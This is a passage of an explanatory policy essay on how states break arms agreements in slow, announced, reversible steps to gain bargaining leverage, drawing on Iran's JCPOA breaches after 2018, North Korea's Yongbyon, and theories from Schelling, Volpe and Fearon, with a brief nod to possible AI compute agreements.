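# Slow, reversible restarts as bargaining leverage after an arms agreement fails

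## What does it mean to break an agreement in measured, reversible steps?

On 5 November 2019 Hassan Rouhani, then president of Iran, announced that technicians would start injecting uranium gas the next day into centrifuges at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant in the mountains near Qom. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, Iran had promised not to enrich uranium there for 15 years. The United States had left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Rouhani presented the restart as a response that Iran would reverse if the remaining parties kept their commitments. "This fourth step is reversible," he said, in a translation by MEMRI, a media-monitoring institute.

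Iran did less at Fordow than the plant allowed. According to Davenport (2019), in *Iran Newly Breaches Nuclear Deal*, the JCPOA had let Iran keep 1,044 centrifuges there, and its atomic energy organisation assigned 696 of them to enrichment. They would enrich to 4.5 percent, slightly above the agreed ceiling of 3.67 percent and far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. Davenport estimated the gain at about 15 percent of Iran's enrichment capacity at the time. Iran also asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors declared nuclear sites, to have inspectors in the plant on the day of the restart. They found a gas cylinder connected to two of the six cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), while another two were fully equipped but idle, according to the IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report* (2019). Rouhani demanded an end to the sanctions on Iran's oil and metal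 exports, as well as banking transactions that worked. If the other parties did not meet these demands within 60 days, Iran would take another step.

A government practices calibrated noncompliance when it breaks an agreement in limited, announced steps and chooses their size and timing to influence the other parties. Iran after 2018 is the clearest candidate. It is less clear whether the term fits North Korea, which reopened its Yongbyon nuclear site after an earlier agreement collapsed in 2002. The same question would arise if a state left a future agreement on the computing power behind advanced AI.

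### Four marks, each a matter of degree

A step of this kind is limited, announced, timed to a demand and reversible. The Fordow step meets some of these criteria better than others.

A restart is "limited" relative to the technical maximum pace, which is the fastest restart that a state's equipment, material and staff would allow if politics did not matter. Iran was well short of that pace in late 2019. Brewer and Tabatabai (2019), in *Understanding Iran's Nuclear Escalation Strategy*, noted that its stock of enriched uranium was growing gradually, that it was enriching to just under 5 percent, and that Fordow was running below its pre-agreement capacity. In 2013, with more machines and material, Iran held over 7,000 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to less than 5 percent and could have produced enough weapons-grade material for one bomb in two to three months, according to the Arms Control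 Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran's Retaliatory Moves*.

Announcing a step matters because nobody can respond to a step they have not heard of. Fordow is a weaker example of this than it looks, because Iran gave only a day's notice there, compared with the 60 days it gave the Europeans to respond when it announced its first breaches in May 2019. Brewer and Tabatabai add that Iran had unveiled new centrifuge research only days before Fordow, and that many people inside and outside the country had taken that to be the fourth step. The other side can offer concessions to prevent a step only if the announcement leaves time to do so.

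Iran demanded the economic benefits it had lost when the United States left the agreement, and it attached a date to each refusal to comply. Crisis Group's *U.S. Maximum Pressure Meets Iranian Maximum Pressure* (2019) describes the steps as "carefully calibrated" to make diplomacy more urgent without causing an immediate proliferation emergency.

Reversibility is the most disputed of the four. Operators can shut off the gas at Fordow in a day, and the Arms Control Association (2024) counted that restart among the early breaches that were "quickly and fully reversible". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was already objecting at the time in *Iran Commits Multiple Violations of the Nuclear Deal, Several Non-Reversible* (2019). Both can be right because they were judging different lists of steps. Iran was also testing advanced centrifuges in 2019. As Brewer and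 Tabatabai observed, it could remove those machines but could not erase what its engineers had learned from running them. Reversibility therefore has to be judged step by step, whatever a president promises about all the steps together.

### Secret cheating, sprints and withdrawal

When diplomats signed the JCPOA, the physicist and arms control analyst James Acton (2015) described three ways Iran might try to build a bomb in *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal*. It could renounce its commitments, expel the inspectors and build openly. It could attempt breakout, using its declared facilities (the sites it had reported to inspectors) and hoping to finish before anyone stopped it. Or it could build a parallel programme in secret, which he called sneak-out and thought was the most likely.

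Calibrated noncompliance, like breakout, takes place at a declared facility in front of inspectors. But a state that is breaking out wants to shorten the time others have to react, whereas Iran in 2019 gave them deadlines. Calibrated noncompliance differs even more from sneak-out, because a hidden centrifuge puts no pressure on anyone until someone finds it.

A closer comparison is "creep-out", a term Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, used for a state that slowly lets its stock of enriched uranium exceed an agreed limit. His example, in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, came from Iran in 2013 to 2015. *Creepin'*, an article in The National Interest, stretches a similar term to cover both open and covert activities, provided they stay too small to provoke serious reprisals. Creeping states also move in small steps, but they don't announce them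 or say what they want in return for reversing them, so their aim is to keep the gains rather than trade them.

Formal withdrawal is a legal act that can accompany a restart at any speed. Rouhani said in May 2019 that Iran would reduce its commitments but stay in the deal, as Good Authority reported. His foreign minister, Javad Zarif, went further and described the Fordow step as a remedy under paragraph 36 of the JCPOA, in remarks that Crisis Group collected. The European parties disagreed and called the step a "regrettable acceleration" of Iran's disengagement. North Korea, by contrast, expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) the next month. We can infer a good deal about its attitude to the treaty from this, but not much about how hard it then ran its reactor.

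### How a state gets to a bomb's worth of material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, using centrifuges that spin uranium gas so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. Each machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many in series. They measure the effort in separative work units (SWU).

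Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren calculates that making one kilogram of 93 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 202 separative work units (SWU). Starting from reactor fuel at 5 percent, it takes 19.7 kilograms of fuel and only 58 more SWU. Producing that fuel had already taken about 144 SWU (19.7 kilograms at 7.29 SWU each), or 71 percent of the work. For uranium already enriched to 60 percent, the figure is 97 percent. A crude count of atoms shows why. Of every thousand atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235, the kind needed for a weapon. Reaching 5 percent means removing about 860 of the others, which leaves only about 130 to remove on the way to weapons grade.

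Breakout time is how long a state would need, working as fast as technically possible, to reach a dangerous threshold such as enough material for one bomb. For uranium, it depends on the number and quality of the centrifuges, and on how much enriched uranium the state already has and how highly enriched it is. Heinonen assumed that producing enough for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). In 2015 Iran was running about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges, each producing at most 1 SWU a year, so starting from natural uranium it would have needed 5,000 ÷ 9,000 of a year, or between six and seven months.

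| Centrifuges running | Natural uranium only | With a stock of gas at 3.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | about 9 months | 7 to 8 months (500 kg in stock) |
| 9,000 | 6 to 7 months | 3 months (7.5 to 8 tons in stock) |
| 18,000 | about 3 months | 4 to 6 weeks (7.5 to 8 tons in stock) |

Breakout time covers only the production of material for a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, a state would still have to turn the gas into a metal core, assemble the device and fit it to a missile, all of which would take several months or longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) warns that the usual estimates also leave out secret plants. Analysts still use breakout time as a rough gauge of nuclear latency, the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons without yet having built them. Latency may deter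 a state's enemies or tempt them to attack first, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines how Iran fared with it.

North Korea's older route to a bomb uses plutonium. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Operators remove the spent fuel, let it cool for several months and send it to a reprocessing plant, which separates the plutonium chemically. Braun, Hecker and colleagues (2016), in *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework*, estimate that the small reactor at Yongbyon can produce at most about 6 kilograms a year, roughly one bomb's worth. Reprocessing stored spent fuel is faster. Niksch (2003), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, reported that experts thought North Korea could turn its 8,000 stored fuel rods into weapons-grade plutonium in about four months, enough for four to six bombs.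 A state can therefore hold back on either running the reactor or reprocessing its stored fuel.

Outsiders' knowledge of these steps depends on safeguards. A state with a full safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material and related facilities, and the IAEA checks the declaration. Inspectors count and take samples. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* explains that a metal seal on a bolt or door lets them be certain that nobody moved what it secures while they were away. Cameras and radiation detectors monitor the site between visits. Together these measures provide what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. If a state breaks the seals or removes the cameras, that continuity ends, and inspectors cannot simply restore it later, as a Georgia Tech explainer stresses. Heinonen estimated that the agency would catch an unconcealed violation within about two weeks, but that one Iran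 tried to hide could take three months to confirm.

### The bargains

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 was a freeze. North Korea stopped its small reactor and its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, halted construction of two much larger reactors, and agreed to store its 8,000 spent fuel rods without reprocessing them, all under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States agreed to organise a consortium to build two light-water power reactors by a target date of 2003, and to arrange 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first of them was running. Niksch notes that North Korea would dismantle the old plants only when the new reactors were complete. The means of restarting therefore stayed on the site for the life of the agreement. The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States confronted North Korea over a secret uranium programme and the consortium stopped the oil shipments.

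Under the JCPOA, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to cut its installed centrifuges to 6,104 first-generation machines, with 5,060 of them enriching, for ten years. For 15 years it would hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and enrich to no more than 3.67 percent. The negotiators chose these limits to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. Iran also accepted monitoring that went well beyond ordinary safeguards, and the other parties lifted nuclear sanctions. Iran kept to the terms for a year after the American withdrawal, then on 8 May 2019 gave the remaining parties 60 days to provide relief. *The Step-by-Step Unravelling of the Iran Nuclear Deal* (Mairson, 2019) follows this sequence. By 2026 the agreement was effectively no longer in force.

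An AI compute agreement, still a proposal, would limit or monitor the chips and data centres that developers use to train advanced AI. Under such an agreement, the closest equivalent to an enrichment plant would be a fab, a semiconductor chip factory.

### Recognising a deliberately slow restart

To say that a state held back is to compare what it did with what it could have done. The pace ratio puts that comparison into a number:

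pace ratio = observed output ÷ output at the technical maximum pace, over the same period.

A hypothetical plant with 10,000 centrifuges, each capable of 1 SWU a year, could deliver 5,000 SWU in six months at full capacity. Suppose inspectors weigh its product after six months and find 137 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent. Each kilogram takes 7.29 SWU to produce, so the plant did about 1,000 SWU of work. Its pace ratio is 1,000 ÷ 5,000, or 0.2.

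The numerator of that fraction is fairly reliable where inspectors have access, but the denominator is an estimate. If 4,000 of the machines turn out to be beyond repair, the maximum falls to 3,000 SWU and the ratio rises to 0.33. If instead the state had 5,000 working machines in storage and could have installed them by the halfway point, the maximum is 6,250 SWU and the ratio drops to 0.16. The output of working machines is also uncertain. Heinonen estimates that Iran's first-generation model produces between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year.

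Output has to be measured in units of enrichment work, because a kilogram of uranium at 60 percent takes about 17 times as much work to produce as a kilogram at 5 percent. The ratio should also be reported with the enrichment level, because it misses one kind of restraint. A plant that runs every centrifuge at full speed but stops at 5 percent scores 1, the maximum, even though its owners may be holding back on what worries their adversaries most.

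A low ratio can also have more than one cause. In 2015, with an interim nuclear agreement in force, Iran had about 9,000 centrifuges running and another 9,000 installed but not operating, so about half of its installed machines were in use. Iran might have been showing restraint, or the idle machines might not have worked well.

Broken equipment is often a good explanation for a delayed restart. The Yongbyon reactor appears to have stood dormant from 2009 until 2013, which could be mistaken for patience. Braun and colleagues suspect a cooling problem, because North Korea had blown up the cooling tower in 2008 and the reactor ran again once builders had finished a pump house for the neighbouring reactor. If production had to wait for a repair, the state was not holding back. A delay looks deliberate when working machines stand idle and someone can confirm that they work. At Fordow, inspectors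 could confirm this for the first two cascades Iran used, which had been spinning without uranium since January 2016.

A shortage of parts shows up in procurement, in stripped machines, and in one stage of production stalling while the others move ahead. But the delays it causes can be hard to distinguish from political ones. In 2006 Ri Hong Sop, the director at Yongbyon, told visitors from Stanford University that work on a larger reactor was slow because imports were difficult and North Korea had to make everything itself. In the same conversation he said that he had sent a schedule to his superiors and was waiting for instructions. Either the import problems or the wait for instructions could explain the delay, and probably both contributed.

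Sabotage should show up as a sudden fall in activity on a particular date, followed by evidence of damage and repairs. A government that has just lost a hall of centrifuges has every reason to describe the slowdown as goodwill, so an announcement of restraint is much stronger evidence if it comes before the slowdown than after it.

When a government is deadlocked at home, it misses dates and its officials contradict one another about what comes next. Iran did little of this in 2019. It took its steps about 60 days apart, and Brewer and Tabatabai judged that each one came from the highest level of the regime with input from its main power centres, although they also saw signs of an argument in Tehran over how hard to push.

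The most serious mistake would be to read a quiet declared site as restraint when the real work is happening elsewhere. While Yongbyon was frozen and under seal, with a pace ratio of zero, North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, apparently from 1995. By Acton's count, Iran failed to declare three of the four facilities where it had enriched uranium. Cameras at a declared plant can't detect such work. Inspectors can look for it by tracking uranium ore concentrate, centrifuge components and imports, as the JCPOA allowed, and by checking for traces of material in unexpected places. In November 2019, the IAEA reported that Iran was still honouring the extra monitoring, but also that inspectors had found uranium particles at a site Iran had never declared.

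A state may also move slowly on purpose for reasons unrelated to bargaining. The Washington Institute's *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* describes Iran as preferring small steps because a dash would risk detection and attack, and says it had advanced this way for nearly thirty years. A merely cautious state has little reason to publicise its steps or offer to halt them in exchange for concessions. Its pace should not change much when the other side makes or breaks a promise, whereas a bargaining state should adjust its pace in response. North Korea did this on a small scale in early 2008, while it was disabling Yongbyon under a later agreement. Its workers cut the unloading of fuel from the reactor to 30 rods a day so that the other parties could catch up with their commitments.

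## Why would a state restart more slowly than it could?

A state that runs a plant at a fifth of its capacity gives up most of what it could gain by breaking an agreement. A government might accept that loss because it wants something from the other parties more than it wants the uranium, or because it fears an attack if it goes faster. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, explained in the 1960s how a state can extract concessions by starting something harmful and offering to stop. Later work on preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later, explains the fear of attack.

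### Starting something that the other side can stop

Schelling coined the word compellence for using threats or pressure to make another state do something, whereas deterrence aims to stop it from acting. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), he wrote that the two differ in timing and in who has to move first. To deter an invasion, a state can lay a minefield and wait. To make an occupying army leave, it usually has to start doing harm and continue until the army goes, since starting is often the only way to commit itself.

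A state that restarts its program to gain leverage must choose an action that it can bear to continue for as long as the pressure takes to work. It must also be able to stop or reverse the action, because otherwise the other side gains nothing by complying. Schelling recalled a film in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where the money is. The mate laughs, because a man with his throat cut can't tell them. A state that rushes to finish a bomb makes a similar mistake if it wanted relief from sanctions, because once it has carried out its threat, the other side can no longer prevent the bomb by lifting them.

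A compellent threat also needs a deadline. Schelling observed that a deadline that is too short makes compliance impossible, and one that is too long makes it unnecessary. Iran's 60-day intervals in 2019 fit this advice. He also warned against an advance so slow that it never arrives, so a state can restart too slowly as well as too fast.

Schelling borrowed the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law, where courts sometimes hold responsible whoever could still have avoided a collision when the other party no longer could. In a confrontation, he argued, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves this last chance to its opponent. Harry Truman did something similar in June 1945, after French troops had occupied part of northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. Instead of trying to dislodge them, Truman told Charles de Gaulle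 that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and the French withdrew. A nuclear restart similarly leaves the next move to the other parties, because the centrifuges are already running and the stock grows every week until those parties act.

In Schelling's account of "salami tactics," a state takes small steps so that no single one seems worth a war. He gives the example of a child who isn't allowed in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and never does anything much worse than he was doing a moment earlier. States violate truces in the same way, through violations that gradually grow. The tactic doesn't always work. Schelling wrote that the Soviet Union used it in Cuba for a long time, apparently unaware that American tolerance had a limit.

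A government using salami tactics hopes that nobody will react, while one using compellence needs a reaction. A government that takes small steps and announces them wants to alarm the other parties enough to bring them to the table but not enough to make them fight. Schelling called this starting "in low gear". He imagined a driver who slowly approaches the car blocking his way and nudges its fenders instead of speeding at it. He can keep pushing if the other driver yields and cut his losses if not, but a nudge is less convincing than speeding at the car.

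Publicity can also make a demand harder to meet. Giving in to a compellent threat looks like submission, whereas a state that yields to deterrence can say that it never meant to act. Schelling therefore saw some merit in vague or private demands, which others can meet with less embarrassment. A president who sets public deadlines gains clarity but gives up that advantage.

### Why more capacity can mean less leverage

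The threat "One more step and I shoot" works only if the person hearing it believes that stopping will save him. Schelling thought such assurances were harder to give when compelling an opponent than when deterring one. Tristan Volpe, a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, built a theory of nuclear bargaining around how a state can prove that one concession won't lead to a second demand.

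In *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) asked why states acquire the ability to make bomb material and then wait, sometimes for decades. He argued that many of them were using this ability to bargain. Finished nuclear weapons are poor tools for extracting concessions, because their owner must decide whether to use them and few demands would make a threat to do so believable. A growing nuclear programme requires no such decision. It continues unless the other side makes concessions or intervenes, so the other side has the last clear chance to stop it.

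The bargaining state has to convince its target that it will move towards a bomb if refused and will refrain if satisfied. More nuclear capacity makes the threat easier to believe but the promise harder to believe. Tristan Volpe calls this the threat-assurance trade-off in his 2023 book *Leveraging Latency*, according to New Books Network's summary. In an NPS Foundation interview titled *Tristan Volpe, PhD*, he likened the resulting leverage to an upside-down U. States with very little nuclear capacity or a great deal of it have few bargaining advantages, while those in the middle can do well.

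South Korea tried to bargain with an early-stage nuclear programme in the 1970s, when it wanted to keep American troops from leaving. It had little more than French contracts for a reactor and a reprocessing plant. The United States put the whole security relationship in doubt, and South Korea cancelled the reprocessing contract. A programme at this stage is also easy to attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

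A state with an advanced programme can make a frightening enough threat, but it has to do more to make a promise of restraint credible. If it could make a bomb's worth of material within weeks, it has to dismantle more and admit more inspectors than a state that would need years, because it could otherwise break its word before anyone responded. The programme also becomes harder to give up at home. The government has spent heavily to set it up, the staff have learned to run it, each plant makes the others more useful, and scientists, officers and politicians come to depend on it. Volpe calls this path dependence, an economists' term for a process in which each step makes the next more attractive and turning back harder. A leader may want a deal and still be politically unable to make one.

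Volpe argues that a state's bargaining leverage peaks when it first becomes able to produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb. Producing this material is the main bottleneck, and only a few dozen states have ever built the plants to do it. A state that can produce it can plausibly threaten to go further, but still needs time to accumulate enough for a weapon. During that time, other states can catch it cheating and punish it, which makes its promise to stop credible enough to be worth concessions. Volpe sorts his episodes by level of threat, which rises from moderate to severe once the state has a bomb's worth of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or could produce that much at short notice.

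| | Strong promise of restraint | Weak promise of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate threat** | Concessions likely: Italy in the 1960s, West Germany 1969, Japan 1972, North Korea 1994, Libya 2003 | Stalemate: Japan 1964, North Korea 1993, Iran 2005 |
| **Severe threat** | Concessions possible, but at a high price to the state making the promise: Iran 2013 | Sanctions and resistance: North Korea 2006, Iran 2009 |

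Japan bargained with an ally, the United States, which still governed Okinawa. Japan's first home-built reactor started up in 1962, its scientists separated plutonium in experiments, and construction of a commercial reprocessing plant began in 1964. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato linked the country's nuclear future to the return of Okinawa, but did so privately to protect the alliance. Japan recovered the island in 1972. It later expanded its nuclear industry without losing the benefits, because its promise was firm by then. Volpe counts Japan as past the fissile-material threshold partly because of those experiments, so the threshold is less sharp than it looks on the curve.

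In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) tested the idea on South Korea, Japan and North Korea, and the 2023 book uses Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. These governments did not necessarily start their programmes to bargain. In *Threatening Proliferation*, Volpe (2018) notes that some turned to diplomacy only when outside pressure or technical trouble forced them to.

His evidence is more useful for judging when nuclear bargaining works than how common it is. He deliberately left out states that made no demands, such as Iraq under Saddam Hussein, so we can't tell from his cases what share of states with idle centrifuges are bargaining. It is also hard to judge how strong a promise was without looking at whether the other side accepted it.

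Volpe's curve plots leverage against capacity, not speed, so applying the theory to a restart takes one more inference. A state reopening an enrichment plant already knows how to make fissile material. It therefore starts near or past the point of greatest leverage, and running at full speed soon reduces that leverage. Going slowly gives it longer to promise restraint without giving up too much, which matters only if it wants to trade.

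### Fast shifts in power and preventive war

War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should always leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight anyway. Part of his answer is that a rising state cannot bind itself. Even if it sincerely offers generous terms today, nothing will stop it from demanding more once it is stronger.

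Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism links several kinds of war, and that the dangerous shifts in power are both large and rapid. Powell argued that when a shift is large and rapid enough, the rising side is certain to want to break its promises. Its opponent foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, gives a simple version. Two states divide a territory worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the rising state wins with probability *w*₁ in the first period or *w*₂ in the second, and the winner keeps everything from then on. War costs the declining state *c*, and it values the second period at δ times the first. Peace is impossible if

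*w*₂ > [(1 + δ)/δ] × *w*₁ + [(1 − δ)/δ] × *c*.

If the declining state cares equally about both periods, δ is 1 and the condition becomes *w*₂ > 2*w*₁, so war comes when the rising state's chance of winning is about to more than double.

Suppose the territory is worth 1 in each of two periods, the rising state's chance of winning a war is 0.2 now and will be 0.5 later, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.1. If the declining state fights now, it has an 80 percent chance of holding the territory in both periods, which is worth 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. In peace it can get at most the whole territory now, worth 1, plus what it could hold out for later, which is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Since 1.4 is less than 1.5, it fights. If the rising state's chance will increase only to 0.3, the later share is 0.6 and peace is worth up to 1.6, so the two can make a deal.

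A state that restarts slowly is trying to stay on the peaceful side of such a threshold. If a month of enrichment changes little, the other parties lose little by talking for another month. But many small shifts add up, and opponents can work out the total.

Chadefaux then asked why a rising state would not trade away some of its future strength. In his model, war never occurs when states can bargain over the sources of their power as well as territory, because the rising state can make its promises credible by giving up the means of breaking them. A government does something similar when it leaves working centrifuges idle and offers to remove them in exchange for concessions. In practice, such bargaining can fail when one side cares more about the future than the other, or when third parties or domestic politics make the necessary concessions too hard to accept.

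Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that the threat of preventive war is enough to deter a military build-up that opponents can fully see. If a state can hide the build-up, it may hope to present opponents with a fait accompli, which they must accept or fight to undo, and they may attack on suspicion alone. By this reasoning, inspectors at a declared plant partly protect the state that admits them, because their reports reduce suspicion about that plant, though not about sites they never visit.

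### An invented example

A few invented numbers show how the hope of concessions and the fear of attack could combine. They describe no real country. Let *p* be the pace of the restart, from 0 for a closed plant to 1 for the technical maximum. Faster work wins more concessions, but each increase adds less than the one before, so the concessions are worth 10√*p*. The chance of attack is 0.4*p*², which is negligible at low speed and 40 percent at full speed. An attack costs the state 20 and ends any hope of concessions. The expected value of the restart is then

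(1 − 0.4*p*²) × 10√*p* − 20 × 0.4*p*².

At a pace of 0.36, the concessions are worth 6 and the chance of attack is about 5.2 percent, so the expected value is 0.948 × 6 − 0.052 × 20, or about 4.7. At full speed, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, which is worse than leaving the plant closed.

Now suppose the state also values progress towards a bomb for its own sake. It receives a prize of 50*p* on top of the concessions if it is not attacked.

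| Pace | Chance of attack | Value, concessions only | Value with the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 4.1 | 13.9 |
| 0.36 | 5.2% | 4.7 | 21.7 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 4.4 | 26.9 |
| 0.8 | 25.6% | 1.5 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 40% | −2.0 | 28.0 |

A state that wants only concessions does best to restart at about 37 percent of its maximum pace. A state that wants a bomb does best at about 80 percent, because going slower than it could helps it avoid attack. An outsider who found a plant running at 80 percent of capacity therefore could not conclude that its owners were open to a deal.

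The example assumes that concessions keep growing as the restart speeds up, all the way to full pace. Volpe would expect them to shrink once the state's promises stopped being believable. Including that effect would lower the best pace for a bargaining state.

### Resolve or weakness?

Other governments have to guess why a state took a small step. It may be showing that it can and will do more. It may be afraid of sanctions or bombing, or its machines may not work. An official who favours pressure can cite the small step as proof that pressure is working and ask for more, while a colleague who favours talks sees the same step as a chance to negotiate.

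Bargaining theorists usually test a signal by asking whether a bluffer would find it too damaging to send. Volpe uses Fearon's distinction between tying one's hands, which makes breaking a promise more damaging later, and sinking costs, which means accepting a loss up front. A small, reversible step does little of either. It is easy to take and undo, so a timid state and a determined one might both take it.

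The circumstances of a step can be more informative than the step itself. A government that takes its next step on the announced date despite a fresh threat of sanctions gives decent evidence of resolve, because it has accepted a risk it could have avoided. Inspectors can provide evidence of restraint by confirming that good machines are standing idle. Volpe adds that a state can reassure others by leaving its plants exposed to attack, as a kind of hostage. By that logic, Fordow was better suited to showing resolve than to offering reassurance, because it was inside a mountain. A government that wants to do both needs separate actions, and its audience may notice only one.

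### Is latency a useful idea?

Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, doubts that nuclear latency is precise enough for this sort of theorising, and calls the concept "slippery" in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024). Latency is a continuum, and almost any reasonably sophisticated country is somewhere on it. Who holds the capacity also matters as much as how much they hold. Nobody worries much about Germany's share in the enrichment company URENCO, but many people worry about Iran.

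But Ford accepts that latency is real and can deter. In 2024 he thought that Iran's closeness to a weapon had made President Biden more reluctant to see Israel strike. He disagrees with Volpe about how leverage changes as a state gets closer to a bomb. Ford says that if latency does give a state coercive or deterrent power, that power presumably grows as the state gets closer, while Volpe argues that bargaining power rises at first and then falls when the state is close to a bomb.

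Both views could be right if they describe different uses of latency. A state that wants others to leave it alone needs them to fear what it might do, and may need to promise them less than a state that wants sanctions lifted. That would give it a reason to go faster and further. But Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist who has studied latency as a deterrent, argued in SMA's 2025 talk *Influence Without Arms* that many states may do better with latency than with an arsenal. A later interview in War on the Rocks lists conditions for making latent deterrence work, including the means to produce fissile material and the ability to reassure others, so a state using latency to deter others still has to reassure them.

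Ford's point about identity still holds despite this reply. How fast a state can restart before others become alarmed will differ from state to state, and no general theory can predict it.

### Patient weapon-building

A more damaging objection is that slow steps are only a cautious way of building a bomb. Vipin Narang's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) separates hedging, in which a state keeps the option of a bomb without deciding to build one, from active pursuit of a weapon. Some states that pursue a weapon sprint, building openly and as fast as they can, which suits those with little to fear from attack. Others hide the work or rely on a powerful state's protection. On this view, a vulnerable state may advance slowly only because it would be bombed if it sprinted, and its talk of concessions is a way to buy time.

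Volpe concedes that his theory falls short if a state wants the bomb above all else, because such a state never intended to trade. Former American officials told him that the North Koreans had tried to get the benefits of a deal while keeping their weapons programme. He doubts that this explains every case. He is not sure that Iran always wanted to produce weapons, and even in North Korea, a leader who wanted a deal might have faced elites with too much invested in the programme to give it up.

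The physics of enrichment supports the sceptics' view. Most of the work comes early, so a state can stop at 5 percent and still be well on its way to weapons grade. It can also add centrifuges first, so that the remaining enrichment takes less time. Volpe includes this among the existing explanations for why states wait, which is that they pause to build the capacity to make many weapons quickly if they later decide to.

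Pace alone doesn't reveal whether a state is bargaining or patiently building a weapon, as the invented example showed. The state's response when its demands are met is better evidence. A bargainer should stop and be willing to ship out or dilute its uranium, while a weapon-builder will accept the concessions and look for reasons to keep it. This test is hard to apply when nobody makes a serious offer, or when the other side breaks its promises first.

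### Taking instead of bargaining

Dan Altman's *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) raises a different doubt. It found that since 1918, states had gained land far more often by seizing a limited piece and counting on the other side to let it go than by making threats. If states behave the same way with weapons technology, we should expect a government leaving an agreement to skip the deadlines and take what it wants.

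Seizures are easier to count than threats, especially private ones, so the record may overstate the difference. Enrichment also differs from a land grab because troops can occupy an island in a night, whereas a declared plant needs weeks or months to produce enough material for a bomb, with inspectors watching. Still, a slow restart is a little like what Altman describes. Each step gives the state some uranium or experience without anyone's consent, and other states must decide whether to undo it.

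A state has less reason to restart slowly when the response window is short. This window is the time the other parties have to act before they can no longer answer a violator's gain. If a state at full speed could finish before they acted, it would be less likely to be attacked. In the invented example, full speed becomes the best choice for the state that wants a bomb once the chance of attack at that speed drops from 40 percent to below about 36 percent. For the state that wants only concessions, the chance has to drop below about 18 percent. The incentive to hold back may therefore weaken as a restart goes on, because each slow step that adds to the stock shortens the time needed to finish at full speed and leaves the others less time to stop it.

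## Did Iran hold back after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018?

Iran held back for most of the period between the American withdrawal in May 2018 and January 2020, but less toward the end. For a year it broke none of the deal's main limits, and then it abandoned them one after another. By the winter of 2019–20 its stock of enriched uranium was growing about eight times as fast as in the previous summer. Even then it did not enrich to 20 percent, reinstall the thousands of centrifuges it had in storage or shut out the inspectors.

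### A year of compliance

On 20 May 2019, a year after the United States left, Iran had 174.1 kilograms of enriched uranium, below the JCPOA limit of 202.8 kilograms. Both figures count only the weight of the uranium itself; the JCPOA states the limit as 300 kilograms of uranium gas. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) also reported that Iran had no more than the permitted 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, that it had not enriched uranium above 3.67 percent, and that there was no nuclear material at Fordow. Iran had installed up to 33 advanced IR-6 centrifuges, and its discussions with the agency about them were still unresolved.

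Iranian officials called this policy "strategic patience". According to Brewer and Tabatabai, the officials hoped that European governments would counter the American sanctions if Iran kept its side of the bargain. Some in Tehran already doubted this. In November 2018 a senior Iranian diplomat said that Europe would have done more to help if Iran had responded to the slow pace of sanctions relief by overproducing enriched uranium. Omer Carmi, a former Israeli military analyst, highlighted the remark in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Six Potential Nuclear Steps*, published just before Rouhani announced the first breaches. The remark is some of the most direct evidence that Iranian officials saw enrichment as a way to pressure Europe.

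The United States then made compliance harder. In April 2019 it announced an end to the waivers that had let eight countries buy Iranian oil. On 3 May it revoked two more waivers, which had allowed Iran to send abroad its surplus enriched uranium and heavy water, which is used in some reactors suited to making plutonium. Without those exports, Iran could stay under the caps only by cutting production, so it could exceed the caps without building anything.

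### Five steps in eight months

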